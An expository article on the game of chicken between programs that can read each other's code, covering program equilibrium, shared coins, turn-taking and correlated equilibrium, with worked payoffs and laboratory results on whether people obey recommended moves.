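# Shared coins and turn-taking in the game of chicken between agents that can read each other

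## The game of chicken between agents that can read each other

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Whoever swerves first loses face, and if neither swerves, both may die. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to this contest. Biologists study the same game as hawk–dove, in which two animals compete for a resource they cannot share.

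The players can also be computer programs, which can read each other before they move. This makes crashes easier to avoid, up to a point. But a program that reads its opponent and sensibly swerves may end up swerving every time.

### Two versions of the game

The two moves are Dare and Yield, and a crash is when both players dare. A game is chicken if each player does best as the only one to dare, second best if both yield, third best as the only one to yield, and worst in a crash. The exact payoffs can vary, but the payoff for mutual yielding matters a great deal, so this section uses two versions of the game that differ only in that number. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

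| Game A | Other dares | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Yield | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

| Game B | Other dares | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Yield | 2, 7 | 3, 3 |

In Game A, the two players collect a total of 12 if both yield and 9 if only one does, so mutual yielding is the best joint outcome. In Game B, they collect only 6 in total if both yield, and their total is highest when exactly one yields.

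A best response is the move that earns a player the most against a given move by the other. Yield is the best response to Dare, since 2 beats 0, and Dare is the best response to Yield, since 7 beats both 6 and 3. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Both games therefore have two pure equilibria, meaning ones without randomness: the first player dares and the second yields, or the other way round. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which they dare. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) contrasts chicken, where the best response to a player who dares is to yield, with the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated.

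There is a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose the other player dares with probability p. In Game A:

- Dare earns 7(1 − p).
- Yield earns 2p + 6(1 − p), which comes to 6 − 4p.

A player has no reason to randomise unless the two moves earn the same, which happens at p = 1/3. Each player then earns 7 × 2/3 = 4.67 on average, and they crash in 1 round out of 9. In Game B, Yield earns only 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, so the two moves earn the same at p = 2/3. Each player then averages 7 × 1/3 = 2.33, and they crash in 4 rounds out of 9. Because mutual yielding is worth so little in Game B, it takes a much higher risk of a crash to stop a player from daring.

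Two players who randomise in Game B earn 2.33 each on average, only slightly more than the security level, which is the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The security level is 2 in both games. A player who always yields gets at least 2, because the worst the other player can do is dare. Daring with any positive probability q lowers this guarantee, because the player then earns only 2(1 − q) against an opponent who dares.

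Any sensible arrangement for playing chicken has to avoid both crashes and exploitation, where the same side yields every time. Exploitation is harder to eliminate than it looks because it is a Nash equilibrium. The exploited player earns its security level by yielding, and daring would reduce its payoff to 0.

### Why a program that reads its opponent can lose

In a program game the players do not choose moves directly. Each submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and the programs' outputs are the moves. ("Open-source game" is another name for the same thing.)

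The obvious program to submit for chicken would read the other program, predict its move, and play the best response. Against a program that ignores its input and always dares, it predicts Dare and yields, so it earns 2 each round while the always-dare program earns 7. *Modal Chicken*, a forum post about agents that reason by formal proof, calls the first program CarefulBot and the second NerveBot, and there too the result follows directly from the definitions.

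The reader is right to yield during play, since yielding is the best reply to a program that is going to dare. Its disadvantage arises earlier, when the players write their programs, because the opponent's author knows that the reader will adapt and can choose the move it adapts to. The always-dare program doesn't have to analyze the reader, as long as its author knows that the reader will look at its code.

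In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams (1983) discussed how a player who can foresee the other's choice ends up worse off if the other player knows about this foresight. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two moves each and strictly rank the four outcomes. Brams counted six, including chicken, in which this foresight gives the other player its best outcome. He tried to resolve the paradox with rules that let the players move again after their first choice. Jordan (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in what he calls normal games.

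The same effect can occur in games without a head-on collision. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, another forum discussion, describes a game in which two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each receives that many dollars unless the numbers add up to more than 10, in which case both get nothing. A human who has heard that the opponent is a very good predictor writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1.

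Learning algorithms can learn to make an opponent yield by daring unconditionally, without anyone programming them to. Hutter had pairs of them play chicken repeatedly, with each able to predict how the other would play against it. A player got 40 for daring alone, 30 if both yielded, 0 for yielding alone and −30 for a crash. The algorithms also anticipated how their opponent would adjust at its next learning step. In one pairing, the learner that assumed larger adjustments by its opponent stopped basing its move on its predictions and drifted towards daring unconditionally. The other learned to yield, and the darer's average payoff came close to 40. When both learners tried to make the other yield in this way, some versions of the algorithms ended up crashing. These are toy experiments, but mutual prediction helped less reliably in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, where neither side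 gains from making the other back down and the same kind of learners mostly ended up cooperating.

### Program equilibrium and Tennenholtz's theorem

Still, programs can do more with source code than predict a move and adapt to it. The standard treatment is Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), although McAfee and Howard had proposed similar set-ups in the 1980s. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different one.

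His example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched ends up worse off.

The same trick works in Game A. Suppose both players submit a program that yields if the other program's text is identical to its own and dares otherwise. The two copies yield, and each player earns 6. A player who submits a different program faces Dare and can earn at most 2. Mutual yielding is therefore the outcome of a program equilibrium, even though it is not a Nash equilibrium of Game A.

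Tennenholtz's theorem extends this to every game of this kind. Some program equilibrium produces a given set of payoffs exactly when two conditions hold. First, the players could have produced those payoffs by choosing their moves independently, with or without randomness. Second, each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can hold it to, which in chicken is the security level of 2. The proof uses a more elaborate version of the text-comparing program. Copies play their agreed parts, but if one player submits a different text, the others play whatever limits that player's payoff the most.

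The theorem does not rule out exploitative outcomes, because a split of 7 and 2 meets both conditions just as 6 and 6 does. The always-dare program and the best-responding reader form a program equilibrium, since no program earns more than 2 against the first or more than 7 against the second. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium between programs that ignore their input. Readable source code adds good equilibria to chicken without removing the exploitative ones.

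Comparing texts is also brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if two people write slightly different versions of the same cooperative program, the programs will defect on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players then lose the gains from cooperation. With the text-comparing program for Game A, the players crash. Later work has therefore turned to programs that simulate their opponent or look for a proof of what it will do, as in Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*.

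The word "independently" in the theorem causes a further problem for Game B. Suppose the players want equal payoffs. If they choose independently, their payoffs are equal only when both dare with the same probability p, and each then earns 3 + 3p − 6p². This is highest at p = 1/4, where each earns 3.375 and they crash in one round out of 16. If a single fair coin decided who yields, each would average 4.5, halfway between 7 and 2, and they would never crash. Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover that outcome because it has no device for correlating the players' moves.

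Others have filled the gap. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Kalai and colleagues proved a general theorem of this type for correlated play. Cooper and colleagues define a version of the program game in which all programs receive the same random sequence along with the source code. They show that programs that simulate each other can then sustain any payoffs that a joint lottery over outcomes could produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than its security level. These include the payoffs of 4.5 each in Game B. But their game provides the shared sequence by definition, and two programs that meet without one would need a source for it.

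### Readable code and readable state

When programs use randomness, it matters what an opponent can read. Readable code means that the opponent can read the program's text. Readable state means that the opponent can also read the program's memory while the program runs, including any random bits it has drawn.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) separates the two cases with a story about Alice, who can pay to analyse a robot that Bob sends to play for him. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the robot picks each move with probability 1/3. Learning only these probabilities doesn't help Alice, but if she can predict the robot's actual move, she wins every time.

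In chicken, unlike in the case of Bob's robot, a program can profit from having an open memory. Take a program for Game B that privately draws Dare with probability 2/3 and Yield otherwise. An opponent that can read only the code learns this probability but can't gain from it, because Dare and Yield both earn the opponent 2.33 on average. An opponent that can read the drawn bit and best-responds to it yields when the program draws Dare and dares when it draws Yield, so the two never crash. The opponent then averages 3.67, while the program averages 5.33. The program would earn 7 against this opponent if it drew Dare every time.

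It also matters when the random draw happens. If Bob rolls a die at home and then sends a robot that can only play rock, anyone who reads its code knows the move. Critch and colleagues note that the founding papers differ on this point. Tennenholtz lets the programs randomise while they run, whereas Kalai and colleagues let only the designers randomise, when choosing which deterministic program to submit. In the second case, anyone who can read the code can in principle work out the move.

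Real programs may be less readable than either case assumes. Duclaux and colleagues mention deployed AI models that others can query without seeing the weights. They model this partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent (a probability distribution over possible programs) instead of the opponent's source code. Reading source code also takes skill. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and the models did worse on programs that use randomness.

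### A shared coin or a rota

Two remedies address both the crash and exploitation. One is a shared coin, a random signal that both sides see and that assigns one of them to dare and the other to yield. It is a simple case of a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint moves in which no player, told only its own move, gains by disobeying. The other is turn-taking, in which the two sides alternate who yields. If both sides comply with either scheme, exactly one of them yields in every round, and each averages about 4.5 over many rounds. In Game B, no scheme can give both players more than that. In Game A, 4.5 is well below the 6 from mutual yielding and slightly below the 4.67 from independent randomising.

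Shared coins and turn-taking raise the same three questions. Where does the coin or the order of turns come from, given that each side would like to bias the toss or dare first? How can each side check that the other is obeying it? And what happens if one side refuses, for instance by submitting a program that always dares?

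## Correlated equilibrium and the traffic light

A coin prevents a crash only if the player who loses the toss then yields. A binding agreement would ensure this, and Luce and Raiffa let players sign one in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. In their example, two players want to pick the same option but disagree about which. If they match, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, depending on the option. If they don't match, each loses 1. When a fair coin picks the option, each player averages 1.5. Independent random choices can't give both players that much. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) cites this as an early example of a correlated equilibrium. The agreement doesn't need to be binding, because a player who ignores the toss while the other follows it would cause a mismatch and lose 1.

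Robert Aumann developed a general theory of such signals in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024) write in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* that he was mainly interested in players who base their moves on events whose probabilities they disagree about, such as horse races or elections. The 1974 paper became famous for the special case in which the players agree on the probabilities. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann gave a simpler definition and illustrated it with the payoffs of Game A.

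### The obedience constraints

Suppose a mediator draws a pair of moves from a probability distribution that both players know, and tells each player only its own move. The mediator cannot enforce these moves. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying if the other obeys.

In symbols, let p(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends move a to player 1 and move b to player 2, and let u(a, b) be player 1's payoff when they play those moves. For every move a that the mediator might recommend to player 1, and every move a′ that player 1 could choose instead, the following must hold:

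Σ_b p(a, b) × (u(a, b) − u(a′, b)) ≥ 0

The sum runs over player 2's moves. Player 2 has matching inequalities, and both players' inequalities are called the obedience constraints. The difference u(a, b) − u(a′, b) is what player 1 gains by obeying when player 2 plays b. Dividing p(a, b) by the total probability of recommendation a gives the probability that player 2 has heard b, given that player 1 has heard a. This division doesn't change the sign of the sum, so the inequality compares player 1's expected payoffs from obeying and from playing a′, given that it has heard a.

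In chicken, each player has two constraints, one for each move it might hear. In a distribution that treats the players alike, each player is the only one to yield with probability s. Both yield with probability y and they crash with probability c, so 2s + y + c = 1. In Game A, a player who hears Dare compares 7s from obeying with 6s + 2c from yielding. A player who hears Yield compares 2s + 6y from obeying with 7y from daring. In Game B, 3 replaces 6 in both comparisons. The constraints simplify as follows.

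| | A player obeys Dare if | A player obeys Yield if |
|---|---|---|
| Game A | c ≤ s/2 | y ≤ 2s |
| Game B | c ≤ 2s | y ≤ s/2 |

Players can therefore be willing to obey the signal even if they are often both told to yield in Game A, but only if this happens very rarely in Game B, where a player who dares while the other yields earns 4 more than it would by yielding too.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these constraints, because when the players choose independently, a player learns nothing about the other's move from their own recommendation, and the constraints only require each move to be a best response. Because the constraints are linear, any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

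### The traffic light as a public coin

The usual illustration is a traffic light. *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) considers two drivers at a crossing. A driver who goes alone gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and both lose 100 if both go. If they randomise independently in equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/101 and averages 0. A light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, half the time each way, gives each driver 0.5 on average and prevents all crashes.

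In chicken, green means Dare and red means Yield. A driver who sees red knows that the other sees green and expects it to dare, so yielding is the best response. Daring is the best response for a driver who sees green, because it expects the other to yield. Each obeys because it expects the other to obey. Each driver averages 4.5 in both games.

Each driver sees only one side of the light but can infer the other driver's colour from it, so the light works as a public coin. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, state that a public signal forms a correlated equilibrium exactly when every pair of moves it recommends is a pure Nash equilibrium. The light meets this condition because it picks at random between chicken's two pure equilibria.

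The constraints show only that obeying the recommendation is a best response when the other player obeys too. Duffy and Feltovich point out that a game with a mediator also has equilibria in which both players ignore the recommendations and play as they would have without them. One of these is exploitation, where one driver always goes and the other always stops, whatever the colour. A fair coin that both players can see therefore doesn't protect either of them from an opponent known to dare whatever the coin shows.

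Real traffic lights work partly for other reasons. Roth says that obeying is a best response "at least when roads are busy". On a quiet road, a driver at a red light may doubt that anyone is coming. If an empty side road counts as the other side yielding, running the red light is the better choice when the driver thinks the probability that the road is empty is above 1/3 in Game B, or above 2/3 in Game A.

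Police also fine drivers who run red lights. Fines deter drivers on quiet roads and change which recommendations people will obey. In Game A, a mediator who always recommended mutual yielding would fail, since each player could gain 1 by daring. With a fine of more than 1 for disobedience, both would yield and earn 6. A correlated equilibrium has to work without fines, so obedience to real traffic lights is weak evidence that people would obey a signal nobody enforces. Laboratory experiments, including one by Duffy and Feltovich, test this more directly.

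### Private recommendations in Game A

Under a public coin, the players never both yield, because a player who knew the other was about to yield would dare. The mediator can sometimes get both to yield by leaving each uncertain about what the other has heard. Aumann's example for Game A gives probability 1/3 each to (Yield, Yield), (Dare, Yield) and (Yield, Dare), and none to a crash.

A player who hears Dare can infer that the other has heard Yield, so obeying gives 7 and yielding gives 6. A player who hears Yield knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard Yield or Dare. Obeying then gives an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and daring gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Neither player can gain by disobeying alone, and each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, compared with 4.5 from the public coin and 4.67 from independent randomising.

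The original 1974 version needs no spoken recommendations. As Forges and Ray describe it, a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the device picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. Player 1 dares on A and otherwise yields, while player 2 dares on C and otherwise yields. If the device picks B, both yield, but neither knows that the other is yielding.

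Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes a defective traffic light, in which a driver who sees green knows only with some probability that the other side has red. Aumann's light is defective in a different way, because a driver who sees green can be sure that the other side has red, but a driver who sees red can't be sure that the other side has green. Sometimes both drivers see red and stop, which is valuable in Game A.

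The mediator can improve on equal thirds by recommending mutual yielding more often. Any probability placed on a crash is wasted, because the mediator could shift it to the other outcomes in proportion and raise both payoffs without breaking a constraint. With c = 0, the probability of mutual yielding is y = 1 − 2s, and each player averages:

9s + 6(1 − 2s) = 6 − 3s

So the mediator wants s as small as possible. The constraint y ≤ 2s becomes 1 − 2s ≤ 2s, so s must be at least 1/4. The best symmetric correlated equilibrium therefore puts 1/2 on mutual yielding and 1/4 on each outcome in which one player yields, and it gives each player 6 − 3/4 = 5.25.

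At these weights, a player who hears Yield expects the other to yield with probability 2/3. The expected payoff is 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 from obeying and 7 × 2/3 = 4.67 from daring. The player is therefore indifferent, and any more weight on mutual yielding would make the player dare. Weights of one third each lower each player's expected payoff by 0.25, but make obeying Yield better than daring by 0.5.

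Forges and Ray give a formula that covers other versions of chicken in which mutual yielding has the highest joint payoff. Let g be what a player gains by daring instead of yielding when the other yields, and let l be what it loses by daring instead of yielding when the other dares. The best s is g/(l + 2g). In Game A, g = 1 and l = 2, so s is again 1/4. The larger g is, the more often the mediator has to pair a Yield recommendation with a Dare to make disobedience risky.

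This depends on each player's recommendation staying secret from the other. If a player told to yield learns that the other was also told to yield, it can earn 7 by daring instead of 6 by yielding. A program whose opponent can read its memory may therefore not be able to use such recommendations.

### Why the coin does badly in Game A and well in Game B

Private recommendations don't help in Game B. If the three crash-free outcomes are equally likely, a player told to yield would earn (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 by obeying and 3.5 by daring, so it would dare. Even if both players obeyed, each would average only 4. Let s be the probability of each outcome in which one player dares and the other yields. Without crashes, the average payoff is 9s + 3(1 − 2s) = 3 + 3s, which rises with s. The fair public coin gives the largest possible s, 1/2. It is therefore the best symmetric correlated equilibrium in Game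 B, but in Game A it does worse than no coordination.

| Average payoff to each player | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst symmetric correlated equilibrium | 3.6 | 2.25 |
| Independent randomising | 4.67 | 2.33 |
| Fair public coin | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Best symmetric correlated equilibrium | 5.25 | 4.5 |

The difference is easiest to see on a graph with player 1's payoff on one axis and player 2's on the other. Each game has three Nash equilibria, which give three points. Their convex hull is the triangle with these points as corners, and it contains every weighted average of the three payoff pairs.

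With a public signal, players can reach only the points in this triangle. Once both have seen the same signal, they are playing ordinary chicken with no private information, so they must play one of its Nash equilibria. The signal can only determine how often they play each equilibrium.

In both games, two corners of the triangle are (7, 2) and (2, 7), and the fair coin gives the midpoint between them, (4.5, 4.5). The third corner comes from independent randomising. In Game A it is (4.67, 4.67), above the line between the other two. The players sometimes crash, but both yield in 4 rounds out of 9, which more than makes up for the crashes. Equal payoffs inside the triangle range from 4.5 to 4.67, so the coin gives the lowest of them. In Game B the third corner is (2.33, 2.33), far below the line, so the coin gives the highest equal payoff.

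Aumann's distribution, which puts probability one third on each of three outcomes, gives expected payoffs of (5, 5) in Game A, a point outside the triangle. Private recommendations can reach this point because they give the players different information.

In Game A, independent randomising only narrowly beats the coin. If only the payoff m for mutual yielding varies, independent randomising earns each player 14/(9 − m). That exceeds the coin's 4.5 only when m is above roughly 5.89, and Game A has m = 6. Private recommendations beat the coin whenever m exceeds 4.5. In Duffy and Feltovich's version of chicken, private recommendations beat the coin but independent randomising does not. A crash pays 0, a lone darer gets 9, a lone yielder gets 3, and mutual yielding pays 7 each. Independent randomising earns 5.4, a fair coin 6, equal thirds over the three outcomes without a crash 6.33, and the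 best symmetric correlated equilibrium 6.43.

Correlation can also make both players worse off, which Duffy and Feltovich say people often forget. In Game A, suppose the mediator recommends each lone-yield outcome with probability 0.4 and a crash with probability 0.2. A player who hears Dare thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3. Daring and yielding then have the same expected payoff, 4.67, so the player has no reason to disobey. A player who hears Yield knows the other has heard Dare, and so yields. The distribution meets every obedience constraint, so the scheme is stable, but each player averages only 3.6, less than from any Nash equilibrium with equal payoffs or from a fair coin.

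### Agreeing beforehand and binding arbitration

In a correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to obey after hearing their recommendation. In 1978, Moulin and Vial proposed a weaker condition, now called coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each player decides before hearing a recommendation whether to let the device choose its move. A player who refuses picks a move without seeing any signal, while the other still follows the device. The device's distribution over pairs of moves is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by refusing.

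Roth gives an example in which the two conditions differ. Two players each choose A, B or C. Each gets 1 if they match on A or B, −1 if one picks A and the other B, −1.1 if they match on C, and 0 otherwise. A device picks one of the three letters with equal probability and assigns it to both players. Signing up gives each player (1 + 1 − 1.1)/3 = 0.3 on average. A player who refuses and picks A or B averages 0, and one who picks C does worse, so both sign up. But a player who could back out after hearing C would do so, because switching to A or B gives 0 instead of −1.1.

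Chicken has no such gap because, as Forges and Ray note, the two concepts coincide when every player has only two moves. A player who refuses the device in order to dare every time gains or loses only in the cases where the device would have said Yield, and the obedience constraint already covers those. In Game A, suppose a device recommends mutual yielding with probability 0.8 and each lone-yield outcome with probability 0.1. Signing up gives an expected payoff of 5.7, while refusing and always daring gives 7 × 0.9 = 6.3, so a player would neither promise to obey the device nor obey it when told to yield.

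A binding arbitrator, by contrast, makes the decision for the players. Once both have signed, neither can disobey or play on its own while the other remains bound, so the arbitrator needs no obedience constraints. To sign, each player only has to expect at least its security level of 2. In Game A an arbitrator can impose mutual yielding, for 6 each. The text-comparing programs achieve the same without an arbitrator, because each dares against any program that differs from it. A mediator who only makes recommendations can't make that threat, and can't get them more than 5.25 each. In Game B an arbitrator who wants equal payoffs can do no better than toss the same fair coin.

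### Where the distribution comes from

The definition assumes a distribution that both players already know and accept. It doesn't specify who chose that distribution, and in chicken the players have opposing interests in which one is chosen. A coin that lets player 1 dare 90% of the time gives expected payoffs of 6.5 to player 1 and 2.5 to player 2. Both would still obey it, because both of its outcomes are pure Nash equilibria. The obedience constraints therefore can't resolve a dispute over how to bias the coin.

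Aumann proved in 1987 that play follows a correlated equilibrium whenever each player maximises its expected payoff given its information and all players share a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. No one has to toss a coin or announce a recommendation. The probabilities describe the players' uncertainty about each other's choices, and each player may pick a definite move. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can arise from some pattern of information under these conditions.

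This argument depends on the common prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial, and Duffy and Feltovich report an objection by Gul that a theory should explain how players come to share their beliefs. Aumann defended the assumption by arguing that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, but he conceded that the theory loses most of its force without it. For example, suppose both players in chicken see the same coin, but each is almost certain that it will favour them. Both obey it, and each expects a payoff of nearly 7, although no outcome of Game A gives the players more than 12 in total.

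Players can also reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator by adapting to past results. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, players repeat a game and track their regret. In chicken, a player that has just yielded calculates how much more it would have earned by daring in all the rounds in which it yielded. If this regret is positive, the player switches to Dare with a probability proportional to it. Otherwise it yields again. A player that has just dared does the reverse calculation.

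If all players follow this rule, the long-run frequencies of the joint moves converge with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria. A player's average regret for not replacing Yield with Dare is the sum in the obedience constraint, with the sign reversed and past frequencies in place of the mediator's probabilities. So once no positive regret remains, the frequencies satisfy the constraints.

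In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell adapt the procedure to players who know only their own available moves and the payoffs they have received, and every limit point of the frequencies is still a correlated equilibrium. Foster and Vohra had obtained a similar result for players who best-respond to calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted. For example, the other player dares in about 30% of the rounds in which the forecast chance of daring was 30%.

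Simpler learners compare their results only with what a single fixed move would have earned over the whole history. Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, shows that if such learners have no regret in the long run, their play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In chicken, this is the same as the set of correlated equilibria. Roth shows that for one algorithm of this kind, with k moves and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, about 4 log(k)/ε² rounds are enough to bring each player's average regret down to ε, regardless of the number of players.

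These results show how correlation can arise from a shared history, but they guarantee convergence only to the set of correlated equilibria. That set includes the fair coin, every biased coin, and the distribution with a crash in one round out of five. It also includes exploitation, in which player 1 always dares and player 2 always yields, because that outcome is a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium.

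## Whether people obey recommended moves

A player who obeys a recommendation relies on the other player to obey too, but can't be certain that a stranger will. How confident they need to be depends on the payoffs. In Game B, the loser of a public coin toss does better by yielding only if the winner dares with probability above 2/3, while the winner does better by daring as long as the loser yields with probability above 1/3. In Game A these thresholds swap, so the winner has to be fairly sure that the loser will obey.

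Economists have run several laboratory experiments to test whether people obey recommended moves. In all the chicken experiments below, the pair earns at least as much in total when both players yield as when only one does, which makes these games closer to Game A than to Game B.

### Good and bad recommendations

Duffy and Feltovich ran the broadest test, with 192 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each played 40 rounds of chicken against changing opponents, 20 with recommendations and 20 without. Both players got 0 if they crashed and 7 if they both yielded. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Participants saw only their own recommendation but knew the probabilities used to generate it. The instructions said they were free to ignore it, and a quiz checked that they understood this.

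Each session used one of four distributions:

- A fair coin, which picked each lone-yield outcome half the time. Full obedience would pay 6 on average.
- Equal thirds, which added mutual yielding as a third equally likely outcome. Full obedience would pay 6.33.
- A distribution with crashes, which picked each lone-yield outcome with probability 0.4 and a crash with probability 0.2. Full obedience would pay 4.8, less than the 5.4 from independent randomising.
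- Mostly mutual yielding, with probability 0.8, and 0.1 for each lone-yield outcome. Full obedience would pay 6.8.

The first three are correlated equilibria. The fourth is not, because a player who hears Yield and expects the other to obey would average 6.56 by yielding and 8 by daring.

Raw obedience rates can mislead, because people who ignore the recommendations will still follow many of them by chance. Players who randomise independently in this game yield 60% of the time, so they would follow 60% of the recommendations to yield. Comparing how often people dared after each recommendation is more informative.

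| Recommendations | Dared after hearing Dare | Dared after hearing Yield | Crashes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.9% | 5.39 |
| Fair coin | 56.7% | 22.3% | 11.3% | 5.65 |
| Equal thirds | 73.5% | 26.8% | 14.0% | 5.44 |
| With crashes | 47.7% | 36.9% | 19.2% | 5.18 |
| Mostly mutual yielding | 51.1% | 39.2% | 16.9% | 5.35 |

The fair coin and equal thirds changed behaviour a lot, and the other two distributions changed it little. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if these form a correlated equilibrium and pay more than the Nash equilibrium they would otherwise play. Participants learned to ignore the fourth distribution even though it offered the highest payoffs to a group that obeyed, which is evidence against the idea that they were just trying to please the experimenter.

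A referee suggested another possible explanation, that some participants may have given up on the arithmetic. Under the fair coin and equal thirds, the probabilities a participant has to infer about the other's recommendation are always 0, 1/2 or 1, while the other two distributions require thirds or ninths.

Disobedience can also sustain itself. Under the distribution with crashes, a player told to dare would average 6 by daring and 5.67 by yielding if the other player always obeyed. If the other player obeys at the rates in the table, both moves average about 5.4, so the first player no longer has a reason to obey. Under the fair coin and equal thirds, people who followed more of their recommendations made better choices on average, because enough others obeyed.

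Even there, the benefits were modest. People obeyed 67% of the fair coin's recommendations, and both members of a pair obeyed in only 45% of cases. With equal thirds, those figures were 73% and 53%. Average payoffs did not differ significantly between the four distributions. A fair coin would eliminate crashes if everyone obeyed it, but in this experiment it only reduced them from about 16% to 11% of games.

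### A public coin against private recommendations

People in that experiment obeyed equal thirds slightly more often than the coin, but obeying it also paid more. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, chose payoffs that remove this difference. A crash pays 2, a lone darer gets 17, a lone yielder gets 11, and mutual yielding pays 14 each. Both schemes then pay 14 on average, and no correlated equilibrium has a higher joint payoff. A separate group of 48 people played 20 rounds under each scheme, with new random pairs every round.

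People obeyed 78% of the coin's recommendations and 72% of the private ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clear after Yield, which they obeyed 88% of the time under the coin and 75% under the private scheme. This may be because disobeying Yield lowers a player's payoff more under the coin. A player told to yield by the public coin knows that the other was told to dare, so daring would reduce the player's payoff from 11 to 2. Under the private scheme, the other may also have been told to yield, and disobeying lowers the payoff by only 3 on average. After Dare, disobeying lowers the payoff by 3 under both schemes, and obedience was similar, at 69% and 65%.

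People yielded 75% of the time after hearing Yield, but this is weaker evidence of obedience than it looks, because players who randomise independently in this game also yield 75% of the time. The private recommendations still affected people's choices, since they dared 65% of the time after hearing Dare and 25% after hearing Yield.

Nearly a third of the people who won the public toss yielded, which is odd because they knew that the other player had been told to yield, and daring would have paid them 17 instead of 14 if that player obeyed. Bone and colleagues suggest that yielding looked safe, since it pays 11 or 14 while daring pays 2 or 17. With these payoffs, daring is worthwhile only for someone more than 75% sure that the other player will yield. The winners may also have hoped that both players would yield and earn the same amount.

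Obedience to the coin rose from 76% in the first ten rounds to 81% in the last ten. Obedience to the private recommendations fell from 74% to 69%.

### Playing without a signal

Without recommendations, Duffy and Feltovich's participants behaved overall much like players who randomise independently. Both dared in 16% of games, exactly one yielded in 50%, and both yielded in 34%, against predictions of 16%, 48% and 36%. The two players' choices were no more correlated than chance would produce. People may expect more correlation than this. In *Correlated beliefs*, Cason, Sharma and Vadovič (2020) asked one group to rank the likely outcomes of games between strangers, and a substantial proportion of the rankings were consistent with a belief that the strangers' choices were correlated.

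Talking before a game can lead players to correlate their moves. Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, let people talk before a three-player game in which two of the players wanted the same outcomes. Those two correlated their moves in a way that Nash equilibrium doesn't explain.

A shared history could also coordinate players without any talking, according to Hart and Mas-Colell's results on players who respond to regret. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, tested this with 136 people playing chicken (another 138 played a different game). Players got 100 each if they crashed and 500 each if both yielded. If only one yielded, that player got 200 and the other got 600. Each person played eight matches of 50 rounds, with the same partner throughout each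 match. There was no coin, mediator or chat.

The screen showed participants information for calculating regret. In the "average" version, they saw what each move had earned them per round so far. In the "counterfactual" version, they saw what the other move would have earned in the rounds where they had made their current choice. Some participants had little other information and did not know their opponent's payoffs. Others could also see the table of their own payoffs and their opponent's past moves and payoffs. The following figures cover the last 30 rounds of each match.

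| Information and regret display | Both dared | One yielded | Both yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, counterfactual | 7% | 85% | 7% |
| Low, average | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| High, counterfactual | 17% | 26% | 58% |
| High, average | 23% | 34% | 44% |

Friedman and colleagues wanted to know whether pairs would reach Aumann's equal thirds, the best symmetric correlated equilibrium in this game. Most pairs in the first row instead settled close to one of the pure equilibria, with the same person yielding almost every round. This exploitation arose even though neither person could commit to daring in advance or see what the other was earning.

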